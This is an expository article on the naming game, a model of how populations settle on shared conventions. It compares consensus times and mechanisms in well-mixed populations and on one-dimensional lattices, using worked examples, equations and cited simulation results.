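# How network structure decides whether a population settles on one convention or several: well-mixed, spatial and random networks compared

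## The naming game and how agreement is measured

A convention is a way of doing something that people follow because others follow it too, although another way would have worked as well. Greetings are a standard example. As *Convention for One Thought* (2026) notes, some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works as long as both people do the same. People can greet a neighbour without knowing what the whole country does, so a population that settles its greetings pair by pair may end up with one global convention or several regional ones. Which of these happens, and how long it lasts, depends heavily on who meets whom.

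Physicists and computer scientists have studied that dependence mostly with a simple model called the naming game, in which pairs of simulated agents try to agree on a name for an object.

### Where the model comes from

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of convention in 1969. It starts from problems like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), where two people want to have dinner together, do not care which of two restaurants they go to, and gain nothing if they go to different ones. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring problem of this kind, and it perpetuates itself because nobody has a reason to deviate while the others conform. A convention always belongs to a particular population, so a region can have one even if the country as a whole does not. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone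 knows that everyone conforms, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

Luc Steels, a researcher in artificial intelligence, ran the Talking Heads experiment, which opened at an exhibition in Antwerp in 1999. Software agents looked through movable cameras at geometric figures on a white board and made up words for what they saw. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) also describes the naming game, which Steels had devised to study vocabulary alone. Each agent kept a score between 0 and 1 for every word it had heard for a meaning, and used the word with the highest score. After a success, it raised that word's score by 0.1 and lowered competing words' scores by the same amount. In one simulated run, five agents with five meanings to name agreed on a full vocabulary within 250 games.

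In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues removed the scores and kept only a list of names. This version is the minimal naming game, called the "naming game" from here on. Its agents have no common knowledge. In *The Emergence of Consensus*, Baronchelli (2017) compares it to one of Lewis's signalling games, except that the agents adapt to experience instead of reasoning about one another. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) report an experiment in which people played a version of the game.

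### The rules

The naming game has N agents and one unnamed object. Each agent has an inventory of the names it remembers, which starts empty. Each interaction involves two neighbouring agents chosen at random, with the roles of speaker and hearer also assigned at random.

- If the speaker's inventory is empty, the speaker invents a new name and says it. Otherwise the speaker says one of the names in its inventory, each with equal probability.
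- If the hearer does not have this name, the interaction is a failure. The hearer adds the name to its inventory, and the speaker changes nothing.
- If the hearer has the name, the interaction is a success. Both agents keep this name and delete all others.

Every invented name is new, so no name can stand for two objects, and a population with many objects would play a separate game for each. The model therefore has only one object. The rules also assume that the hearer can find out which object the speaker meant, for instance because the speaker points at it.

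An agent that knows only name A needs at least two interactions to switch to name B. It must first hear B in a failed interaction, which leaves it with both names, and then take part in a successful interaction using B, after which it drops A. In the voter model, an older and simpler model of opinion, an agent can switch in one interaction by copying a neighbour's state.

On networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others, the order in which the speaker and hearer are picked also matters. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, points out that an agent with many neighbours is more likely to be picked as somebody's neighbour than as the first random pick. The "direct" game picks the speaker first, then a hearer from among its neighbours. The "reverse" game picks the hearer first. The "neutral" version draws a link and assigns the two roles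 by coin toss.

### Six games among four agents

The table shows one possible run with four agents, Ada, Ben, Cal and Dee, any two of whom can meet. It lists their inventories after each game.

| Game | What happens | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dee | Total words | Different words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ada invents "tiko" and says it to Ben: failure | tiko | tiko | – | – | 2 | 1 |
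| 2 | Cal invents "mula" and says it to Dee: failure | tiko | tiko | mula | mula | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | Ben says "tiko" to Cal: failure | tiko | tiko | mula, tiko | mula | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | Ada says "tiko" to Cal: success | tiko | tiko | tiko | mula | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Ben says "tiko" to Dee: failure | tiko | tiko | tiko | mula, tiko | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | Dee says "tiko" to Cal: success | tiko | tiko | tiko | tiko | 4 | 1 |

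A game in which the speaker invents a name always fails, because the hearer cannot already know it. Names also spread only through failed games. In game 6 Dee knew two names and was as likely to say "mula" as "tiko". Had Dee said "mula", Cal would have added it to its inventory and the competition would have continued. "Tiko" won because Ben happened to meet Cal in game 3 and Ada happened to follow up, not because it was a better name.

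### Four measures

The last two columns of the table show two of the usual measures. The total number of words, N_w, is the sum of the lengths of all inventories, so it measures how much memory the whole population is using. The number of different words, N_d, counts each name once, however many agents know it. The success rate, S(t), is the probability that the interaction at time t succeeds, which researchers estimate by running the simulation many times. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, for example, averaged 3,000 runs for a population of 1,000 agents. The consensus time is the number of interactions until every agent has the same single name.

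Consensus means N_d = 1 and N_w = N. Both conditions are necessary. After game 1 in the table, for example, only one name exists, but two of the four agents have never heard it.

A success rate of 1 does not prove consensus. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008) point out in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* that if all agents had identical inventories of several names, every interaction would succeed, but the population would still have to choose among the names. They therefore also track an overlap measure, which equals 1 only at consensus. It is the number of names two agents share, divided by the product of their inventory sizes, averaged over all pairs.

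For regional conventions, the more important trap is that the success rate can be high, though below 1, while the population is still split. After game 2, Ada and Ben say "tiko" and Cal and Dee say "mula". If anyone can meet anyone, two of the six possible pairs match, so the success rate is one third. If the four agents stand in a row in that order and can meet only their neighbours, two of the three possible pairs match, so the success rate doubles to two thirds even though the inventories are the same.

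In a row of 1,000 agents, where the left half uses "tiko" and the right half uses "mula", 998 of the 999 neighbouring pairs match. If agents talk only to their neighbours, the success rate is therefore 99.9 per cent, even though the population is evenly split between the two words. If any agent can talk to any other, the same split gives a success rate of about one half.

### Who can meet whom

In a well-mixed population, any agent can interact with any other. Physicists also call this a "complete graph", "homogeneous mixing" or "mean field". On a lattice, agents interact only with their nearest neighbours, of which there are two on a line or ring and four on a square grid. In a random network, each agent also has a short list of contacts, but they can be anywhere in the population. The standard construction, the Erdős–Rényi network, links each possible pair of agents with the same small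 probability p, so an agent in a population of N has about Np neighbours on average. Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues, in *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*, use it as their prototype of a network without hubs, which are agents with far more neighbours than most.

These networks differ in how far apart two agents are. With 10,000 agents on a ring, a name takes 2,500 steps on average to get from one agent to another. On a 100-by-100 grid with opposite edges joined, it takes about 50. In a random network where each agent has about ten neighbours, it takes about four, and in a well-mixed population it takes one.

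The networks also differ in the number of pairs that can meet. This affects the early success rate, because at first almost the only interactions that succeed are between agents who have met before. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, in *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, derive from this that the early success rate grows in proportion to t/E, where t is the number of interactions so far and E the number of possible pairs. For 1,000 agents, E is 499,500 in a well-mixed population and only 1,000 on a ring, so success initially rises about 500 times faster on the ring. Yet the ring takes about N^3 interactions to reach consensus, while the well-mixed population takes about N^1.5. Neighbours on the ring agree quickly, but on different names in different places, and agents must abandon all but one of these names before the population reaches consensus.

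### Why consensus is certain in the end

Regional conventions in the naming game are always temporary if the population is finite and the network is connected, meaning that a chain of links joins any two agents.

Consensus is irreversible. Once every agent has the same single name, the speaker can only say that name, the hearer always knows it, and neither has any other name to delete.

Second, consensus can be reached from every possible state. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues prove this for a well-mixed population by constructing a run of games that leads there. One agent speaks twice to each of the N − 1 others and always says the same name, A. Each hearer knows A after the first game and has only A after the second, at the latest. The run takes 2(N − 1) games. On any other connected network, the speaker does the same with its neighbours, they pass A on to theirs, and so on outward until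 A has reached everyone. An agent that has only A keeps only A while passing it on, so 2(N − 1) games are again enough.

Such a run is improbable but possible. Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, notes that an agent invents a name only while its inventory is empty, and that an inventory never empties once it has filled, so at most N names can ever exist. The population therefore has finitely many possible states, and the probability of the run is at least some p > 0 from any of them. The chance that the population has not reached consensus after k stretches of 2(N − 1) interactions is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

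A permanent split requires something outside these assumptions, such as a network in two disconnected pieces or rival groups of agents who never give up their names. In all other cases the only question is how long the rival conventions last, and Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues say that their proof does not indicate this. For ten well-mixed agents, the chance that 18 successive draws pick exactly the speakers and hearers the proof requires is below one in 10^35, while the growth law from simulations suggests that consensus takes a few dozen interactions. Almost every population therefore reaches consensus by some other, much likelier route. On a large network that route may still take so long that a split looks permanent to anyone who stops watching too early.

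### Counting time

Published consensus times are measured in different units. The 2006 papers by Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and their co-authors count single interactions. Dall'Asta and colleagues often plot their results against t/N, because most comparable models in physics take N interactions as one unit. Foxall lets every agent speak once per unit of time on average, which also comes to N interactions per unit. Baronchelli's primer on consensus counts interactions per agent, which is the same as counting rounds of N/2 interactions, because each interaction involves two agents.

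Dividing the number of interactions by N/2 gives the number of rounds. A consensus time of order N^1.5 interactions is therefore of order N^0.5 rounds, and one of order N^3 interactions is of order N^2 rounds. The last column of the table applies this conversion to a single simulated run of 10,000 well-mixed agents, which Baronchelli and colleagues reported in 2008.

| Unit of time | Interactions per unit | N^1.5 interactions in this unit | Consensus time of the run with N = 10,000 |
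| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | 1 | N^1.5 | 1,300,000 |
| Round | N/2 | 2 × N^0.5 | 260 |
| N interactions | N | N^0.5 | 130 |

"1.3 million interactions" and "each agent played about 260 times" describe the same run. Likewise, a scaling of N^1.5 in one paper agrees with N^0.5 in another if the first counts total interactions and the second counts interactions per agent.

The exponent describes how the number of interactions needed grows with the population size N. Doubling the population multiplies that number by about 2.8 if it grows as N^1.5, and by eight if it grows as N^3. The exponent leaves out the constant in front, which is about 1.3 for the run in the table, since N^1.5 is one million when N is 10,000. Because of this constant, a network with a larger exponent can still be faster below a certain population size. For example, if one network needed 50 × N^1.5 interactions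 and another needed 0.1 × N^2, the second would be faster for every population below 250,000 agents.

Most of the exponents are fitted to simulations and have a margin of error. Baronchelli gives 1.5 ± 0.1 for the well-mixed case. In an extrapolation from 1,000 agents to 100,000, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the predicted time by a factor of 1.6. For groups of a few dozen, the usual size in experiments with people, the constant factor can easily matter more than the exponent.

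## A well-mixed population, where any two agents can meet

Regional conventions cannot form in a well-mixed population, because it has no neighbourhoods where one name could work well while the rest of the population uses another. A well-mixed population also agrees much faster than one arranged on a line, where regions that each use a single name grow slowly by taking over their neighbours (coarsening).

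Agreement comes unevenly, though. In the run with 10,000 agents that reached consensus after 1.3 million interactions, nearly all of it came late. The agents spent the first 620,000 interactions accumulating names, and almost none of their games in that period succeeded.

### Invention, spread and convergence

Baronchelli divides the process into three phases.

In the invention phase, an agent makes up a name only if it speaks before it has heard anyone else. Roles are random, so about half of the agents do this, producing about N/2 names. The phase is short because each agent plays two games on average in every N interactions. The share of agents that have not yet played falls as e^(−2t), where t counts units of N interactions. With 10,000 agents, it takes about 4.6 units, or 46,000 interactions, for everyone to play, and they invent about 5,000 names. Foxall proves that large populations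 invent about N/2 names in about ½ ln N units. Invention ends almost at once if agents must pick from a limited pool of names, as the language-model agents do in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024).

In the spreading phase, agents pass these names around and nearly every game fails. Partners have rarely met before, since 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs, and strangers are unlikely to share one of the 5,000 names. Inventories therefore grow, and hardly any name dies out. In simulations by Baronchelli and colleagues, the success rate in this phase was about 3t/N^2, where t here counts single interactions. This formula gives a rate still below 2 per cent after 620,000 interactions, when the total number of words peaks.

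In the convergence phase, the success rate rises sharply to 1 and every inventory shrinks to the same name. This phase takes of order N^1.25 interactions, against N^1.5 for the whole process, so its share of the total time is smaller in larger populations. In a population 100 times larger, the share is about a third as big. The exponent 1.25 comes from simulations. Baronchelli and colleagues also give a scaling argument for it, but that argument depends on another exponent from simulations, which describes how widely inventory sizes vary just before convergence.

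Curves averaged over many runs make the transition to consensus look more gradual than it is in any one population. Baronchelli and colleagues compared ten runs with 100,000 agents each and found that the gap between two populations' convergence times could be longer than the transition in either one. They also found that the time of the memory peak is a poor predictor of when a given run will reach consensus.

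### Why N^0.5 names per agent and N^1.5 interactions

The size of the memory peak follows from a simple balance. Suppose that each agent holds k names out of the N/2 in circulation, and that all names are equally common. The hearer then knows the speaker's name with probability k/(N/2) = 2k/N. A failure adds one name to the population's total, and a success removes about 2k, nearly all the names of both agents. The total stops growing when the average gain equals the average loss:

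1 − 2k/N = (2k/N) × 2k

For large N the left side is nearly 1, so k^2 = N/4 and k = N^0.5/2. With 10,000 agents, each agent stores about 50 names. The whole population stores N times as many, a total of order N^1.5.

Memory stops growing while successes are still rare. At the peak, only one game in N^0.5 succeeds, or one in 100 for 10,000 agents, but each success removes about as many names as the 99 failures added.

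The success rate grows as 3t/N^2, and the peak comes when this rate reaches 1/N^0.5, at t = N^1.5/3.

This argument gives an exponent of 1.5 for both the height and the timing of the peak, which agrees with the simulations, but its constants are poor. For 10,000 agents it gives a peak at about 330,000 interactions, while the simulated run peaked at 620,000. One reason is probably that it treats all names as equally common, when some spread much further than others.

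Baronchelli and colleagues estimate the time from the peak to consensus by considering how agents lose names. An agent with several names can drop the extra ones only through a successful game, so consensus requires every such agent to have had at least one success. Around the peak, each interaction includes a given agent with probability of order 1/N and succeeds with probability of order 1/N^0.5. A typical agent therefore waits for about N^1.5 interactions. Waiting for the last of N agents multiplies this by log N, a factor too weak to show up in the simulations.

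They call this argument naive, and it does have a gap. Consensus requires every agent to have had at least one success, but that may not be enough, because different agents could succeed with different names. Two checks still support the argument. In a run with 100,000 agents, some agents had their first success only just before consensus. If the population starts with only two names, the success rate is substantial from the beginning, so the same argument predicts N log N interactions instead of N^1.5. The simulations matched that prediction, including the logarithm.

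### Which name wins

One name wins even though the rules treat all names alike. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. For most of the process, popularity declines smoothly from the most common name to the rarest, and the leader is not far ahead of the next few. The leader then pulls away because agents say a common name more often and their hearers are more likely to know it, so it produces more successes. Each success deletes rival names from the speaker's and hearer's inventories, which makes the leader's next success more likely.

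Names invented early are much more likely to become the convention. Baronchelli and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations with 1,000 agents and found that a name's chance of winning falls exponentially with the time of its invention, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 150 interactions. Only about a quarter of all names are invented in the first 150 interactions, but according to this fit, one of them wins well over half of the time. The advantage is larger in larger populations. The population can still agree when no name has a head start, as it did in a simulation where every agent began with a different name in its inventory.

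### Two names: the equations

The takeover is easiest to follow when only two names are left. A is the share of agents who know only the first name, B is the share who know only the second, and C = 1 − A − B is the share who know both. The table lists every pairing that can change the number of agents who know only the first name.

| Speaker knows | Hearer knows | Probability | What happens | Average change in A-only agents |
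| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| only B | only A | AB | Failure: the hearer now knows both | −1 |
| only A | both | AC | Success: the hearer keeps only A | +1 |
| both | only A | AC | Half the time the speaker says A and drops B; otherwise the hearer learns B | 0 |
| both | both | C^2 | Half the time both keep only A; otherwise both keep only B | +1 |

Each agent makes up 1/N of the population, so over N interactions these changes add up to the following rates, with time in units of N interactions:

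dA/dt = −AB + C^2 + AC

dB/dt = −AB + C^2 + BC

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the first two terms and leaves the growth of the lead:

d(A − B)/dt = C × (A − B)

The larger camp's lead grows in proportion to itself, at a rate equal to the share of agents who know both names. This growth comes from games between an agent who knows only A and an agent who knows both. If the A-only agent speaks, the game always succeeds and both agents keep only A. If the other agent speaks, it says A half of the time. Baronchelli puts the overall chance that both end up with only A at 3/4. An agent who knows both names will therefore probably end up with the name of the next one-name agent it meets, who is more likely to come from the larger camp.

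If the two camps are exactly equal, the lead stays at zero. Setting A = B and dA/dt = 0 gives A^2 − 3A + 1 = 0, so A = B = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382 and C = √5 − 2 ≈ 0.236. *General three-state model with biased population replacement* (2014) and Foxall give the same values. The 2008 paper by Baronchelli and colleagues gives 0.18, but its equations lead to 0.382. At this point about 62 per cent of games succeed, although neither name is winning.

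An evenly split population reaches the balanced point within a few units of time. It would stay there without chance events, but any lead, however small, grows.

### A worked example with 10,000 agents

In a population of 10,000 agents near the balanced point, a lead of 0.01 for A means that 100 more agents know only A than know only B. At first the lead grows as 0.01 × e^(0.236t), doubling about every three units. At that rate it would reach 1 after ln(100)/0.236 ≈ 19.5 units.

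The actual growth slows near the end because fewer and fewer agents know both names. Solving the equations numerically gives a lead of about 0.8 after 20 units and 0.9 after 22. So the population is close to agreement after roughly 20 units, or 200,000 interactions (about 40 per agent).

If N = 10,000 agents each pick one of two names by coin toss, chance alone typically gives one name a lead of about 1/N^0.5, or 0.01. An even start therefore does not delay agreement by much, because randomness in the first games soon produces a lead of this size.

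Foxall proves that, from the worst starting point, a large population with two names takes about 3.118 × ln N units to settle on one. A chance lead takes about 2.118 × ln N of that time to grow, as in the example. The losing name then takes the other ln N to disappear, as its users fall in number by a factor of about 2.7 per unit. For 10,000 agents, the two parts take 19.5 and 9.2 units, or about 29 in total.

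Chance can also reverse a small lead. A rough estimate that adds the randomness of individual games to the equations gives the trailing name about a one in four chance of winning when it is 0.01 behind, and less than one in a thousand when it is 0.05 behind. The risk of reversing a lead of a given size shrinks as the population grows. Baronchelli and colleagues simulated merging two populations that had each settled on a different name. The smaller population's name sometimes won, but less often as the total number of agents increased.

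Once everyone in a large, well-mixed population uses the same name, a new name has almost no chance of replacing it. In *The naming game in language dynamics revisited*, Lanchier (2013) starts with a population in which everyone uses B and one agent also knows A. When that agent meets a B user, the agent speaks and says A with probability 1/4, and the B user learns A. Otherwise the agent drops A. Lanchier proves that A's chance of taking over falls to zero as the population grows. This holds even if A's users speak more often and agents who know both names prefer A, as long as this advantage is less than threefold.

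### Pure imitation is much slower

In the voter model, the listener copies the speaker. A gains one agent if the speaker uses A and the listener uses B, and loses one if the roles are reversed. Both cases are equally likely whatever the shares are, so a lead doesn't grow on average. The shares drift at random until every agent uses the same name.

The voter model differs from the naming game in both which name wins and how long it takes. In the voter model, a name's chance of winning equals its current share. If 5,050 of 10,000 agents use A, B still wins 49.5 per cent of the time, and the same shares give the same odds in a population of any size. Zhang, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models*, calculate that an evenly split population takes about ln(2) × N units of time to settle on one name, where a unit is N interactions. This is about 1.4N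 rounds. For 10,000 agents it comes to about 6,900 units, compared with 29 for the naming game.

Foxall points out that agents who remember only the last word they heard follow the voter model. The naming game therefore differs from the voter model in its intermediate state, in which an agent knows both names. A majority agent who has just heard the minority name usually meets someone from the majority next and returns to knowing only the majority name.

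Whether both agents learn from a success matters less. Zhang and colleagues also studied a version of the two-name game in which only the listener deletes names. Recomputing the table for this version gives a lead that grows at rate C/2 instead of C, and a balanced point with one third of the agents in each state. Agreement takes somewhat longer, but the time still grows only as log N.

Whether the population settles on one name depends on how often agents delete their other names after a match. In *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics*, by Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, agents do this with probability β, so β = 1 is the ordinary naming game. The lead then grows at rate C × (3β − 1)/2. If β is below 1/3, the rate is negative, so any lead shrinks and both names persist alongside a group of agents who know both.

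So even a well-mixed population can stay divided if its agents are slow to give up alternative names. The two names then coexist throughout the population, and no part of it has its own convention. In a finite population the division eventually ends unless β is zero, but it can last extremely long if the population is large.

### What has a proof and what rests on simulation

Foxall proves that consensus from empty inventories cannot come much sooner than N^1.5 interactions. An agent that invents a name keeps it at least until the agent's first success, so the name cannot die out before then. Each success involves only two agents, so the number of names that have died out is at most twice the number of successes so far. Foxall then limits how many agents can know any one name at a given time, which limits how often games succeed. Successes therefore remain far fewer than N until almost N^1.5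 interactions have passed. Nearly all of the N/2 names still exist at that point, so the population has not reached consensus.

Foxall's proof does not give an upper limit on the time to consensus. It covers the invention of the names, their long survival and the contest between the last two, but not the collapse from thousands of names to two. The upper limit of about N^1.5 interactions rests on simulations and on the argument about each agent's first success. The N^1.25 width of the convergence phase also rests on simulations.

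*Undecided State Dynamics with Many Opinions* (Cooper, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, 2026) proves such an upper limit for a similar model, in which each agent holds either one option or none. An agent who meets someone with a different option drops its own and becomes undecided, and an undecided agent adopts the option of the next decided agent it meets. A well-mixed population of N such agents, starting with k options in any proportions, very probably reaches consensus within about kN or N^1.5 interactions, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. If every agent starts with a different option, the limit is N^1.5, as in the simulated naming game, and with two options it is N log N.

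This makes the N^1.5 limit for the naming game more plausible but does not prove it, because the rules differ. Agents in the undecided-state model never remember more than one option, whereas naming-game agents each store about N^0.5 names at the peak. Agreement within about N^1.5 interactions therefore doesn't require large inventories.

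## Agents on a line

On a line, neighbours agree on a name almost at once, but the whole population takes far longer to agree than a well-mixed one. Baronchelli and colleagues explain the delay in their paper on lattices. Small regions that each share one name form within the first few games, and from then on only the borders between them move. The borders wander at random, and the population reaches consensus when the last one disappears.

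### How the first regions form

As in a well-mixed population, about half of the agents invent a name, so a ring of 1,000 agents starts with about 500 names. Each agent on a ring has only two possible partners, so it soon plays again with one who already shares its name. After 100 interactions among 1,000 agents, about 10 per cent of games succeed on a ring, against about 0.02 per cent in a well-mixed population. For N agents, the early success rate on a ring is (N − 1)/2 times the well-mixed rate.

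Names also stay close to where agents invented them, because a name can reach an agent only through its two neighbours, which hear few names themselves. Baronchelli and colleagues found that the total number of words on a line peaks at a value proportional to N, after a time proportional to N. In a well-mixed population, both grow as N^1.5. The number of different names on a line starts to fall right after the invention phase, without the long plateau of the well-mixed case. Marchetti, Heinsalu and Patriarca (2020), in *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics*, repeated the comparison with 1,000 agents and 1,200 runs on a line with two open ends, and saw the same differences.

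After a few games per agent, the line consists of short stretches, and the agents in each stretch use the same name. Names pass only between neighbours, so each stretch is unbroken except for a few strays near its borders.

### Every game at a border

Suppose one region uses the name A and the region to its right uses B. The border between them is the string of agents who know both names, each written C, and its width is the number of these agents. At width 0 the regions touch, as in ...AAABBB....

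Games inside a region always succeed and change nothing, so only the links at the border matter. Each interaction uses one of the ring's N links, chosen at random, so any particular link is used with probability 1/N. If it is the link between the last A and the first B, the game fails, because neither agent knows the other's name. The hearer learns the speaker's name and becomes a C. A border of width 0 can therefore only change to width 1, which happens with probability 1/N per interaction.

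In a border of width 1, ...AACBB..., only the links on either side of the C matter. The table lists every possible game on these two links. The centre of the border is the midpoint between the last A and the first B, so it moves half a place when one of them shifts by one place.

| Speaker | Name said | Hearer | Probability | Line afterwards | Movement of the centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
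| left neighbour | A | C | 1/(2N) | AAABB | ½ right |
| C | A | left neighbour | 1/(4N) | AAABB | ½ right |
| C | B | left neighbour | 1/(4N) | ACCBB | ½ left |
| right neighbour | B | C | 1/(2N) | AABBB | ½ left |
| C | B | right neighbour | 1/(4N) | AABBB | ½ left |
| C | A | right neighbour | 1/(4N) | AACCB | ½ right |

Four of the six games narrow the border to width 0, with total probability 3/(2N). The other two widen it to width 2, with total probability 1/(2N). The border stays the same with probability 1 − 2/N.

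Narrowing is thus three times as likely as widening, the same 3/4 chance as in a well-mixed population. Without this imbalance, agents with two names could keep passing the second name on, and the border could grow into a broad zone of undecided agents.

### How wide a border gets

The same counting works for wider borders. At width 2 (...AACCBB...), games on the two outer links again narrow the border with probability 3/(2N) and widen it with probability 1/(2N). The two C agents play each other with probability 1/N. Both know both names, so their game always succeeds and both drop the same name, which closes the border to width 0 in one step.

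A border of width 3 has two such inner links. If the left pair of C agents in ...AACCCBB... agrees on A, the result is ...AAAACBB..., a border of width 1. If the pair agrees on B, the result is ...AABBCBB..., which has a direct border between A and B and a stray C inside the B region. Baronchelli and colleagues count this as width 0, because simulations show that such fragments soon disappear. They also ignore borders wider than 3, which are very rare.

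This leaves a Markov chain with four states, in which the next width depends only on the current one. The table gives the probability of each change in width as a multiple of 1/N and the share of time the border spends at each width.

| Width | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | Share of time, calculated | Share of time, simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1 | – | – | 133/227 ≈ 0.586 | 0.581 |
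| 1 | 3/2 | – | 1/2 | – | 78/227 ≈ 0.344 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/2 | – | 1/2 | 14/227 ≈ 0.062 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | – | 2/227 ≈ 0.009 | 0.010 |

The calculated shares follow from a balance. In the long run, the border must enter each width as often as it leaves it. Writing P0 to P3 for the four shares, the balance for width 3 is

½ P2 = (1 + 1 + 3/2) P3

so P2 is seven times P3. The balance for width 2 is 3 P2 = ½ P1 + (3/2) P3, which makes P1 39 times P3. For width 0 it is P0 = (3/2) P1 + P2 + P3, which makes P0 66.5 times P3. The shares must add up to 1, and this gives the fractions in the table.

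The simulated shares come from runs that started with a single border, ...AAABBB..., and differ from the calculated shares by at most 0.005. On average, a border contains 0.5 agents who know both names.

Cutting the chain off at width 3 is an approximation. Lanchier's rigorous treatment also limits the width, because the border can in principle take infinitely many forms. It analyses a modified game in which the border never gets wider than 2. For two equally good names, the rates in that game give shares of 17/29, 10/29 and 2/29 for widths 0, 1 and 2, or 0.586, 0.345 and 0.069. Moving the cutoff from 3 to 2 thus barely changes the result.

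### How fast a border moves

Since the border stays thin, Baronchelli and colleagues treat it as a single point at its centre and study how far that point moves. It can jump half a place at any border width. It jumps one place when two neighbouring C agents agree on a name and the border moves past both of them. The largest jump, 3/2 places, happens only when the border is three agents wide and the agreeing pair leaves the third C agent behind the border.

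The diffusion coefficient D measures how fast a randomly moving point wanders from where it started. Here, D is N times half the average squared jump per interaction. Jumps to the left and right are equally likely, so half the average squared jump is the sum, over the three jump sizes, of the squared size times its probability in one direction.

| Jump | Probability in each direction, times N | Value | Squared jump × value |
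| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ | ½ P0 + P1 + P2 + ½ P3 | 319/454 | 319/1816 |
| 1 | ½ P2 + ½ P3 | 8/227 | 64/1816 |
| 3/2 | ½ P3 | 1/227 | 18/1816 |

The last column adds up to D = 401/1816 ≈ 0.221. In simulations, the border's position followed a bell curve around its starting point, and the spread of the curve gave D ≈ 0.224.

The paper's calculation contains two slips. It gives the largest jump as 1, which would make D about 0.215. The correct value is 3/2, as printed in Dall'Asta's doctoral thesis, *Phénomènes dynamiques sur des réseaux complexes* (2006), which contains the full derivation. Both works also give half-place jumps from width 3 a weight of ½, although the games add up to ¾. Correcting this makes D 402/1816, which still rounds to 0.221.

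After t interactions, the average squared distance between a border and its starting point is 2Dt/N, or about 0.44t/N. A border therefore takes about 226N interactions to move a typical distance of 10 places and about 22,600N to move 100. With N = 1,000 agents, that is 226,000 and 22.6 million interactions.

### Merging borders and the N^3 law

When two borders meet, the region between them disappears. If the regions on either side use different names, one border remains between them, so the number of regions falls by one and the average region grows.

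Two borders L places apart need of order L^2 × N interactions to meet. After t interactions, most regions much shorter than (t/N)^0.5 have therefore disappeared, and the remaining ones have a typical length of that order. This slow growth is the coarsening in the title of the paper by Baronchelli and colleagues. Consensus requires a region of length N, so setting (t/N)^0.5 = N gives a consensus time of order N^3 interactions.

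One factor of N in this result arises because only one interaction in N uses any given link, so a border rarely moves. The other two come from the border's random walk, in which the number of steps needed grows with the square of the distance. Simulations by Baronchelli and colleagues also gave an exponent of about 3.

The mathematics of merging particles also supplies the constant. ben-Avraham, in *Complete Exact Solution of Diffusion-Limited Coalescence, A + A → A*, treats points that diffuse along an infinite line and merge when they meet. After a long time, their density is 1/(2πDt)^0.5, whatever their initial arrangement, apart from some exotic ones. For the borders in the naming game, D/N takes the place of D, so the average region has a length of

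(2πD t/N)^0.5 ≈ 1.18 × (t/N)^0.5

If the population starts with only two names, regions grow faster. The neighbours on both sides of a region use the same name, so when the region disappears, both of its borders vanish. *Diffusion-limited annihilating-coalescing systems* (2023) notes that random walkers that destroy each other on meeting are half as dense in the long run as walkers that merge. Regions would therefore be twice as long on average at any given time, but their length would still grow as (t/N)^0.5.

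The formula for region length can also be used to estimate how often games fail. A border of width 0 causes a failure whenever the interaction falls on its link, and a wider border causes one with probability 1/(2N) per interaction. Weighted by the shares of time above, the average is about 0.79/N failures per border per interaction. The table applies these estimates to a ring of 1,000 agents. They are rough once only a few regions remain, because the formula assumes an infinite line.

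| Interactions | Average length of a region | Names still in use | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 | 7 | about 130 | 89% |
| 1 million | 37 | about 27 | 98% |
| 10 million | 118 | about 8 | 99.3% |
| 100 million | 370 | about 3 | 99.8% |

A well-mixed population of 1,000 reaches consensus after roughly 40,000 interactions, if the constant of 1.3 from the run with 10,000 agents holds at this size. After the same number of interactions, the ring still has about 130 names, although nearly nine in ten of its games succeed.

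### The last border

The final stage takes a large part of the time. In the row of 1,000 agents whose left half says "tiko" and right half says "mula", the only border starts in the middle, and the row reaches consensus when the border reaches either end. For a random walk with diffusion coefficient D/N, this takes N^3/(8D) interactions on average, or about 0.57 × N^3. For 1,000 agents that is about 570 million interactions, or 1.1 million games per agent. If each agent played ten games a day, the row would need about 300 years, compared with about eight days for the well-mixed population.

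A ring divided into two equal regions takes about half as long, 0.28 × N^3, because it has two borders and both move. For most of this time the success rate is above 99.8 per cent, and an agent far from a border has no failed games.

### Why a majority does not help

In a well-mixed population, the larger of two camps grows because undecided agents meet more of its members. This does not happen on a line, where an agent on a border of width 1 always has one neighbour who uses A and one who uses B, however long the regions behind them are. The table of games for ...AACBB... is symmetric, so the border is as likely to move left as right.

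When the border between two names moves without bias, each name's chance of taking over the row is about equal to the share of agents who start with it. If the first 900 agents in a row of 1,000 use A and the last 100 use B, A wins about 90 per cent of the time and B about 10 per cent. The odds are the same with 90,000 agents against 10,000. In a large well-mixed population, a name that starts with a tenth of the agents has practically no chance of winning.

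The voter model has this property even in a well-mixed population. On a line, the naming game shares it and also loses its speed advantage. In the voter model, the border has no intermediate state and moves one whole place, left or right, whenever the two agents beside it interact. That gives D = 1/2, so borders diffuse about 2.3 times as fast as in the naming game. Both models take on the order of N^3 interactions to reach consensus, but the voter model takes fewer. Among 10,000 well-mixed agents with two names, the naming game is more than 200 times as fast as the voter model.

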